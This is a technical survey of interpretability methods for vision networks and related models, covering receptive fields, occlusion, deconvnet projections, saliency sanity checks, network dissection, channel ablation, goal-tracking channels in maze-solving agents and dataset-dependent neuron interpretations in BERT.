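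The proof covers simplified networks, with equal or random weights and mostly without ReLUs, but measurements were close to its prediction. Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at the central unit of a layer and 0 at all the others, backpropagated it to the pixels and averaged the result over many runs. In networks of different depths, the effective width grew roughly as the number of layers to the power 0.56, compared with the predicted 0.5.

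They also measured two trained networks with shortcut connections. One, which labelled street scenes, had a full receptive field of 505×505 pixels in its top convolutional layer. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. The field after training covered 30% of the full width and, if round, about 7% of the area. The other network classified 32×32 photographs and had a full field 74 pixels wide. Even after training, its effective field did not fill the 32-pixel image. Training widens the area a unit uses, so that area can't be predicted from the network's layout alone.

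Papers use "receptive field" to mean different things, so it helps to check each paper's definition. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for every pixel that can influence a neuron, which this report calls the full field, and "receptive field" for the neuron's inputs in the layer directly below.

### Covering parts of the image

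Occlusion means covering part of the image and running the network again, which tests a larger change than the very small pixel changes a gradient describes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used occlusion in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to measure the receptive fields of units in two networks with the AlexNet architecture, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 205 kinds of scene.

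For each channel, they took the images with the highest activations from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, every copy with a random patch of 11×11 pixels in a different place, three pixels from the next. The change in activation for each copy gave a map of which places mattered. They then shifted the maps so that the most active unit was always at the centre, and averaged them. The resulting widths, in pixels, were:

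| Layer | Full receptive field | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In pool1 the two widths nearly agree, but by pool5 the measured width is little more than a third of the full one. The comparison omits conv5, but if its measured width lies between those of conv4 and pool5, a bright conv5 cell was probably caused by something within about 30 to 36 pixels of its position. This locates the cause far more precisely than the full width of 163 pixels does, though less precisely than a smooth overlay suggests. The two networks' measured widths differ by less than two pixels in every layer, so the width seems to depend more on the network's layout than on the subject of the training photographs.

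However, the widths vary between channels in the same layer. Those in pool5 have a standard deviation of about 20 pixels, so some channels respond to a much larger area than the average. The widths also come only from the images that activate each channel most, and any such width depends on how large a change in activation must be to count.

The edge filter shows how occlusion works and where it can go wrong. Over a patch with rows of 0 0 1, its activation is 3. Covering either the left or the right column with grey (0.5) lowers the activation to 1.5, while covering the middle column changes nothing, so occlusion correctly identifies the two columns that matter. A uniformly bright patch, with rows of 1 1 1, has an activation of 0. Covering its left column with grey raises the activation to 1.5, because the cover itself creates an edge.

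Occlusion can also miss an area that drives a unit if another area can produce the same response. If a max-pooling window contains two activations of 3, covering the source of either one leaves the pooled value at 3, so the resulting map would show no effect at either place. Covering both at once would reveal the effect, but the number of combinations to test quickly becomes impractical.

### The deconvnet

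Occlusion needs thousands of runs per image and shows only where the cause lies. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see the pattern itself, which is why the nine-image panels in their paper have projections beside the patches. They made these with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in reverse:

1. Run the image forward. At every max-pooling window, record the position of the largest value. They call these records "switches".
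2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool. Put each value back at its recorded position in the larger map, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each value spreads out over the patch it came from, in the shape of the filter's weights, and overlapping contributions add up.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the signal reaches the pixels.

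Suppose the edge filter produced the values 1 and 3 in the top row of a 2×2 pooling window and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. The pooled value is 3, and the switch records its position, the top right. Unpooling puts the 3 back in that position and fills the other three with 0. The transposed filter then turns the 3 into a 3×3 patch in which every row is −3, 0, 3. This patch is a dark-to-bright edge at the place where the filter found one.

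The procedure closely resembles an ordinary gradient calculation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* shows that each step is equivalent or similar to computing the gradient of the chosen activation, and the difference lies in the ReLUs. A gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the input to that ReLU was positive on the way up. The deconvnet ignores this and keeps whatever is positive on the way down. Guided backpropagation, a method from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both conditions. For four ReLUs:

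| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal on the way down | 5 | 4 | −6 | −7 |
| Gradient passes | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule and report in a footnote that the pictures were significantly less clear. But clarity doesn't show that a picture is faithful to the unit.

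Their best-known example of what a projection can add is a channel in the fifth layer. A viewer who saw only its top patches might well decide that the channel had no consistent pattern, because the objects in the foreground, where people naturally look, seem to have little in common. The projections leave these objects out and show the grass behind them.

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the classifier's output and the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. The channel's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. They took this as validation of their other projections too.

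An earlier version of the paper describes the three photographs in the test. In the first, the strongest channel responded to a Pomeranian's face. Covering the face lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible. In the second, the strongest channel responded to writing on a car, but the classifier depended most on a wheel. In the third, the strongest channel responded to human faces, but the classifier was sensitive to a dog. The area that drives a unit can therefore be quite different from the area that drives the network's prediction, even for the most active channel in the layer.

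### Do the projections redraw the photograph?

The switches come from the photograph, so some of what a projection shows may come from them rather than from the chosen unit. *Striving for Simplicity* points out that a deconvnet's picture is conditioned on an image and does not directly show what a unit has learned.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested how much the choice of unit matters. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept its switches fixed. They then projected the most active unit, a random unit, and a random mixture of all the units in the layer back to the image. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers, so one can learn little about a particular unit from its picture.

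The same team estimated how much information about the image the switches hold. They trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from AlexNet's output, with or without extra information from the forward pass. Adding only the switches gave an error 36% lower than adding only a record of which ReLUs were active, and adding both lowered it by a further 15%. They compare the switches to the offsets of the waves that make up an image, which keep the outlines of objects visible even when the strengths of the waves are randomised.

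Even the extent of a projection can mislead. Pictures for single units in the last pooling layer seem to concentrate on one part of the image, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same concentration when the filters had random weights. Brightening a picture showed a weak signal extending to the edges of the receptive field. Luo and colleagues describe the same fading, which occurs whatever is in the photograph.

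Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain how an untrained network can redraw its input. Take a patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0, and four filters that have learned nothing:

```
filter       weighted sum on the patch
 1   1             1
 1  -1             1
-1   1            -1
-1  -1            -1
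```

Only the first two filters respond, and adding them gives 2 0, a brighter copy of the patch. Choosing the filters that responded to the image is enough to recover it, even though the filters contain no information about it. An ordinary gradient adds the filters with positive and negative weights. Subtracting the second filter from the first gives 0 2, which looks nothing like the patch, and with many random filters the result is noise. Rectifying the signal on the backward pass removes the negative weights, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch.

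The deconvnet has no direct record of which ReLUs were active, but max pooling can substitute for one because the largest value in each pooling window usually came from an active ReLU. Nie and colleagues tested this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a small network with random weights, the deconvnet produced only noise until they added a pooling layer, which made the cat recognisable. In a VGG-16 with random weights, it reproduced the photograph's fine detail.

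In a trained VGG-16, the convolutional layers remove patches that their filters don't respond to, so the projection is a partial copy of the input. The choice of output still makes little difference. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the pictures for two randomly chosen categories differed much less with the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than with plain gradients. In another test, a very slight change to a photograph of a panda made the network label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

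This evidence is strongest against pictures of a network's final outputs, because those outputs lie above fully connected layers. Nie and colleagues found that any two units in the first such layer have nearly the same backward picture. Zeiler and Fergus instead projected single activations from convolutional layers, where the trained filters determine which patches remain. The test with the house photograph is closer to their use because it includes the pooled output of conv5, but it also gave an unfavourable result.

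### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output and working down, and checked whether the map changed. A map that stays the same can't show what the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

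Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, a relative of the class activation map that weights each channel's activation map by that channel's average gradient. Guided backpropagation failed, because in Inception v3 its picture of a bird hardly changed even after every layer had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, so their result is only indirect evidence about it, although the mathematics in the previous section suggests the two methods should behave alike.

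They also compared the pictures with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and contains no trained network. The two looked strikingly similar. An edge detector outlines the dog in a photograph of a dog, and a viewer who knows that the network labeled the photograph "dog" can easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

A method that fails the test can still be useful in some settings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. It describes tasks in which each image contained two objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its saliency maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one central object, trained and random networks may produce similar maps partly because there is little else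 to highlight.

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image transformer, by randomising the layers from the deepest to the shallowest and measuring how closely each new map matches the original. The maps changed greatly when all the blocks were randomised, so they depend on what the network learned. However, a map can pass this test and still highlight the wrong area of the input.

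### How far occlusion answers the objection

Occlusion avoids the central problem because it never sends a signal backwards. It covers part of the photograph, runs the network as usual and records the chosen unit's activation. Choosing a different unit or randomising the weights changes that activation. If covering the Pomeranian's face reliably reduces a channel's activation to near zero, the activation depends on the face, at least with that kind of cover.

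The grey-square test is therefore good evidence of which region matters in each of the three photographs, but weaker evidence that the details drawn in the projections matter. A projection that redrew everything near the centre of the receptive field would also contain the face, and covering the face would still lower the activation. If the projection shows two eyes and a nose, for example, the channel may need only the nose. A stricter test would cover each detail separately, and also cover nearby parts that the projection leaves out. Covering those parts should have little effect if the projection is accurate.

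The three cases do not include the grass channel. Its projections are more informative than a copy of the photograph would be, because they omit the foreground objects. But backward projections tend to preserve dense, fine texture and strong edges whatever the unit computes, so grass could appear in them even if the channel responds to something else. To test this, someone could cover the grass in each of the nine patches and leave the objects visible, then do the reverse. If the channel responds to grass, its activation should fall when the grass is covered and largely persist when the objects are. Repeating the test with covers of another colour or texture would show whether the covers themselves had caused the change.

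## What have these views revealed about layers, and have experiments confirmed it?

Covering part of a photograph tests a description of one channel. Researchers have also described whole layers using top images, projections and layer grids. They have tested these descriptions by counting what the channels respond to, removing channels and editing activations.

### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus viewed a random selection of channels from layers 2 to 5 of their network and found that the patterns became more complex with depth. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had channels for text and for textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had more category-specific patterns, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 had channels for whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in many poses.

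Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion without relying on an informal look at sample panels. They kept the trained layers fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer, using photographs from a different collection, Caltech-256. Accuracy was 25% with layer 1, 40% with layer 2, 46% with layer 3, 51% with layer 4 and 66% with layer 5. A linear classifier can only add up weighted activations, so the categories must already be easier to separate in the outputs of later layers. This test applies to whole layers and doesn't show what any single channel detects.

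The lower layers also learned faster. The patterns in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes to develop.

### How pictures led to a better first layer

First-layer filters apply directly to pixels, so a program can draw their weights as small images. When Zeiler and Fergus drew AlexNet's filters this way, they saw very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. Their projections for the second layer also contained artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

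A large stride can create patterns that aren't in the photograph, an effect called aliasing. Suppose the photograph has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter that moves 4 pixels at a time lands on a different part of the stripe at each step and returns to the same part only after 20 pixels, so its activation map shows broad bands that repeat every 20 pixels. With a stride of 2, the filter lands on each stripe at least twice, which is enough to follow the real pattern.

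Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and its stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared. The correct label was missing from the new network's top five predictions for 16.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet. The error rate for the top prediction fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

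AlexNet's designers had split it between two graphics processors, which limited the connections in layers 3 to 5. The new network also removed this limit, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the changes based on the pictures.

### Detectors that nobody labelled

A channel can respond to things the network wasn't trained to label. ImageNet has no category for faces, but channel 151 in conv5 of the Deep Visualization Toolbox's network responds to the faces of people, cats and lions. Yosinski and colleagues moved about in front of a webcam and found that the channel kept responding despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. They also found channels in conv4 and conv5 that respond to text, flowers and fruit. Many ImageNet photographs contain faces or text, and the researchers suggest that the network learned to detect these because they are useful partial evidence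 for other labels. The live demonstration is persuasive, but it doesn't measure how often the channel misses a face or responds to something else.

Zhou and colleagues had already searched more systematically in 2014, in the same scene and object networks whose receptive fields they measured. The scene network had learned categories such as bedroom and art gallery from 2.4 million photographs with no labels for the objects in them. Paid workers looked at the 60 images that activated each channel most, with the responding area picked out. They named a common theme and marked any images that didn't fit it. In each layer, about 60% of the channels had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

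In the scene network's last pooling layer, pool5, 15 channels responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. The object network had 15 channels for dogs, which fits ImageNet's many animal categories. Of the 256 channels in the scene network's pool5, 115 did not detect objects.

To explain why the network had learned these objects and not others, Zhou and colleagues used a separate set of scenes in which people had labelled every object. The number of channels that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a category of scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

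Another test showed that some of these objects affect the network's answers. The team removed objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, until the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom photographs.

### Turning observations into counts

Collecting themes from people is slow for large networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the work using a collection of images in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each channel, the method has five steps:

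1. Compute the activation map for every image in the collection.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the value reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled pixels share by the total area they cover. This is the same overlap ratio that R-CNN uses for regions, and is called intersection over union, or IoU.
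5. Give the channel the concept with the highest ratio, and count it as a detector if the ratio is above 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, they only have to share about 8% of their pixels to reach it. But a high ratio is sometimes impossible. If a channel marks 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 10%, the ratio can't exceed 0.05 even if every marked pixel is correct. The number of detectors depends on the cut-off, although Bau and colleagues found that different cut-offs rank networks in the same order.

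An extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks down the channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The table counts only channels whose theme human raters had confirmed, and leaves out the groups for materials and whole scenes:

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
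| Channels with a confirmed theme | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Object parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |

These counts, from a network trained for a different task, support the progression that Zeiler and Fergus described. Colours account for 63% of the confirmed themes in conv1 but only 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The layers overlap a good deal, however. Object channels are already common in conv3, and conv5 still has 35 channels for colours and textures.

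The automatic labels are less reliable than those people write. In conv5, raters judged 71% of the automatic labels to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of the human ones. In conv1, the figures were 37% and 82%. Vocabulary is part of the problem. For example, people described one conv4 channel as responding to horizontal lines, but the program labelled it "crosswalk".

Automatic counting makes it practical to compare many networks. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects, and a network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. More detectors do not always mean better performance. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in one AlexNet, but its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

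### Are individual channels special?

A single channel might match a concept only because almost any combination of channels would match some concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing conv5's 256 channels with random mixtures of them, using a mathematical rotation that loses no information.

For example, if one channel has an activation f for faces and another has an activation w for wheels, rotating them could give the mixtures 0.7f + 0.7w and 0.7f − 0.7w. The next layer could still recover both activations, because adding the mixtures gives a multiple of f and subtracting them gives a multiple of w. But the first mixture responds equally to faces and wheels, so it doesn't match either concept well.

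Rotating conv5 reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. But after retraining the later layers, Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly the same accuracy with a rotated layer (51.7%) as with the original (51.9%). Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual channels, even though the task did not require it.

Single channels are therefore a sensible place to look, but not the only one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any single number computed from the input, including a weighted mixture of neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

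### How reliable is a detector?

Calling a channel an object "detector" suggests that it responds to most examples of an object and to little else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this in AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Even the most selective channels and units missed many images of their category, responded to many images of other categories, or did both. A few channels in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had called object detectors had the same faults.

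A channel can score well on other measures and still have these faults. For example, a channel whose top 60 images all show lamps has 100% precision on those images, even if it barely responds to the other 940 lamp images in the dataset.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel that does much better, number 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. None of the training labels was for aeroplanes, though images in some categories, such as "runway", often include them. A threshold on the channel's highest activation distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of aeroplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

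Even that allows many false alarms, because aeroplanes are rare in ImageNet. Suppose the threshold correctly sorts 85.6% of aeroplane images and 85.6% of all other images. Only 100 of the 50,000 validation images show aeroplanes, so the threshold would pick out about 86 aeroplane images and 7,200 others. The channel holds a lot of information about aeroplanes, but an activation above the threshold would usually come from something else.

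The test by Gale and colleagues compares AlexNet's channels with ImageNet's categories, so a channel for faces would score badly no matter how reliably it responded to them, because faces appear in photographs from many categories.

### Does removing a detector matter?

A network might not use a channel's response, however reliable it is. Ablation can test whether it does.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the damage from removing a channel with how strongly that channel favours one category. If μ_max is the channel's mean activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean for all the others, then

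selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A channel that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means only one category activates the channel, and 0 means all categories activate it equally.

In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this relationship, and later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or making synthetic images for single units, could therefore be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for whole categories, not for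 features such as a texture or a part.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured how removing a single channel affected accuracy on each category. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, one conv5 channel responded most strongly to images of beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removal reduced accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

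Overall accuracy barely reflects damage concentrated in one category. If all 365 categories are equally common, a 50-point drop in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 50 / 365, or about 0.14 points. A channel whose removal lowers accuracy by 1 point in every category would therefore appear about seven times as important, because overall accuracy would fall by a full point.

Both findings can therefore be true if removing a selective channel concentrates the damage in fewer categories than removing a less selective one does. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern within a single network, where removing more selective channels did less damage overall but more to the category most affected.

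The size of the largest loss will be partly bad luck, because it is the worst of 365 results and each category had only 200 test images. The match between a channel's top images and the categories with large losses is more convincing, because chance is unlikely to link a channel for beds with bedrooms and youth hostels.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues reduced the role of luck by ranking channels on the training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. For ski resorts, the four most important channels in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The layer has 512 channels, and removing different sets of them gave these accuracies:

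| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could barely tell a ski resort from any other scene after the 20 channels most important for recognising ski resorts were removed, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. When only those 20 channels were kept, it recognised ski resorts almost as well as before but failed on nearly everything else. The pattern was similar across all 365 categories. Removing a category's top 20 channels lowered accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average.

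These results show that the network depends on the channels, but they don't show that the labels are right. A channel labelled "snow" might respond to any smooth, bright surface, and removing it would still make the network worse at recognising ski resorts.

### Removing trees and adding doors

An image generator allows a closer check on labels, because the effect of changing a channel appears in the picture. Bau and colleagues applied their method to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that resemble its training images. The GAN's channels act before the picture exists, so a channel that matches trees helps draw them rather than detect them.

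In a GAN that generates outdoor church scenes, setting 20 "tree" channels to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels. Other objects stayed in place, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Because the change affected mainly trees, it supports the label "tree" much better than a drop in accuracy would.

The researchers also raised the activations of 20 "door" channels at chosen positions. A door appeared where one made sense, such as in place of a window, and its size and style suited the building. The same activations produced no door in the sky or on a tree, so the effect of these channels depends on what the rest of the network generates around those positions.

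### Following a goal through a maze

Activation maps are especially easy to read when the input is a map. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that takes an overhead view of a maze as input and chooses the moves of a mouse looking for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top right corner instead.

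One layer, about halfway through the network's 15 convolutional layers, has 128 channels of 16×16 units. Mini and colleagues plotted its activation maps for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In channel 55, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, judging by eye.

They first tested this by replacing the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels hold only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should have the same effect as moving the cheese.

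The team checked 200 mazes at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The changes with matching positions show that the channels also hold other information. A rate of 100% was unlikely even with different positions, because the new position might lie along the same route, or the mouse might have been heading for the corner anyway.

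The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is stronger evidence than an ablation because the researchers could use the map to predict where the mouse would go, not just that it would perform worse.

To measure how well the edit worked, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the target. For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, this is the cube root of 0.324, or 0.69. Unlike the product of the probabilities, the geometric mean doesn't penalise longer paths. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

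Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits were less effective for targets far from the route to the top right corner, which suggests that the corner continued to attract the mouse.

What researchers find in the maps depends partly on how they search them. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected a maze network from the same earlier project. In the first layer, the maps marked walls, paths and corners. In a later block, several maps peaked just below the mouse, but none was active only at the cheese. They suggest that the network may have had little need to find the cheese, because its position varied so little in training, or that the maps were too coarse to show it. They also used a stricter criterion than Mini and colleagues, who looked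 for a patch that moved with the cheese. A map can contain such a patch while also responding to other things.

### Other games, other arrangements

A network with several goals can use the same channels for all of them. In Heist, a related game, the player has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then reach a gem. In one network trained on this game, with five convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four items, with a different average activation for each. Strongly negative activations marked the areas that the player still had to visit, and these activations rose towards zero as the player collected each item. Top images would miss this pattern because they show only the highest activations. A layer grid that draws every negative value as black would also miss it.

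Editing these activations redirected the player too. In a cross-shaped maze with one item in each arm and no locks, the unedited network sent the player to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the player choose the green key in 94%. Setting the activations to zero in three of the arms sent it to the fourth every time. The second edit is better evidence about how the network works, because zero is within the normal range of its activations. An SAE did not find separate features for the four items either. These results come from one small network, so they show that such an arrangement is possible but not how common it is.

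Researchers can't always confirm a map of the goal by redirecting the agent, as they did in the maze. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes work from 2024 and 2025 by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues, who analysed a game-playing agent that plans several moves ahead. The agent uses bidirectional search, which works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Giving the agent a different target isn't feasible in its game, so researchers can't run the same test on it.

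Research from 2026 also found a coarse internal map in an agent built on a large language model. The map includes the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. The researchers recovered it with probes, which are small models trained to predict something from a layer's activations. The encoding is non-linear, so a position need not correspond to a high activation in any one unit, and a heatmap of the layer's units might show no recognisable map.

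## When do the highest-activation images misrepresent a unit?

Channel 2 in conv5 of the Deep Visualization Toolbox's network responds to more than the dogs' faces that appear in all nine of its top images. In a live webcam view, Yosinski and colleagues saw that its activation map was also active over the flowers on a blanket. Neither the top nine images nor their deconvnet projections show flowers, so the channel looks like a dog detector when judged by them alone. The synthetic images show the flowers only partly. Channel 151, the face channel, has a milder version of the same problem because its top nine images are all human faces, although it also responds to cats and lions.

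The highest-activation images can leave out much of what a channel responds to. Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 100 dogs, each giving the channel an activation of 10, and 400 flowers, each giving it 6. All the other photographs give less than 1. The top nine images are then all dogs, and the first flower comes at rank 101, even though the flowers produce more activation in total (2,400 against 1,000). Just nine dogs would have been enough to keep every flower out of the top nine.

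### Looking below the top nine

A longer panel helps little here, because the first flower comes after 100 dogs. Sampling from the whole range of activations works better, but the result depends on how the range is divided. If a program divides the photographs into fifths by rank, the top fifth holds 10,000 of them, and only 500 show dogs or flowers. Nine photographs drawn at random from that fifth would usually include neither. If it instead uses bands of activation, such as 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, the band starting at 6 contains only flowers. Printing the number of photographs in each band would also show that flowers outnumber dogs four to one.

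Real channels are less tidy, and a middle band may mix small or half-hidden dogs with flowers and other things. Sampling can therefore show that a label is incomplete without supplying a better one. Sampling also can't show whether the network uses the weaker response; testing that requires an ablation or an edit like those in the maze network.

### One neuron, three meanings

The top examples also depend on the collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a 2018 language model. They then took individual neurons from its last layer, which gives 768 activations per sentence, and looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most.

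Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly ask about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they describe historical events and begin with a date. Among sentences from novels, they show characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would probably have labelled the neuron with confidence.

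To see how common this is, the researchers prepared three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights), and sentences drawn at random. Two annotators examined each set without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
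|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top sentences rarely turned up by chance, but they changed from one collection of sentences to another. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences farthest along any direction differ between them. Similarly, if someone ranks a country's towns by how far north-east they are, the top ten will be near one another and may all be fishing ports. In another country they may all be ski resorts, because neighbouring towns tend to have something in common even though "north-east" means neither fishing nor skiing.

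Weak responses and a few odd sentences don't fully explain the effect. If each neuron had a single true meaning, it would respond only weakly to the other collections, but the top-ten activations from two collections covered overlapping ranges in 38% of comparisons, so the conflicting patterns are often about equally strong. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences took 48% of the top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, but the effect persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

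To cover the whole range of activations, they also sorted the sentences by each neuron's activation, divided them into fifths and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each fifth. For neuron 275, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, but that is still about 13,000 pairs, far more than chance would produce. Some neurons therefore do track the same thing in all four collections, but the top ten sentences aren't a good way to find out which.

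Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. They studied only text, but a unit's top images also depend on which dataset is searched.

### Random directions

The 82% for random directions is a problem for anyone who studies single units, because if almost any mixture of neurons has coherent top examples, such examples are not a sign that a particular neuron is meaningful.

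Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had made this argument about images. For a layer with activations φ(x) on an image x, they compared the images that maximise one unit's activation with those that maximise

v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

where the weights v₁ to vₙ are random. They did this for a small network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet. With the digits, one unit's top images were mostly 2s with a diagonal stroke, and one random direction's were mostly 2s with a loop at the lower left. In both networks, the random directions looked as meaningful as the units. They concluded that the information is in the space as a whole rather than in its individual units.

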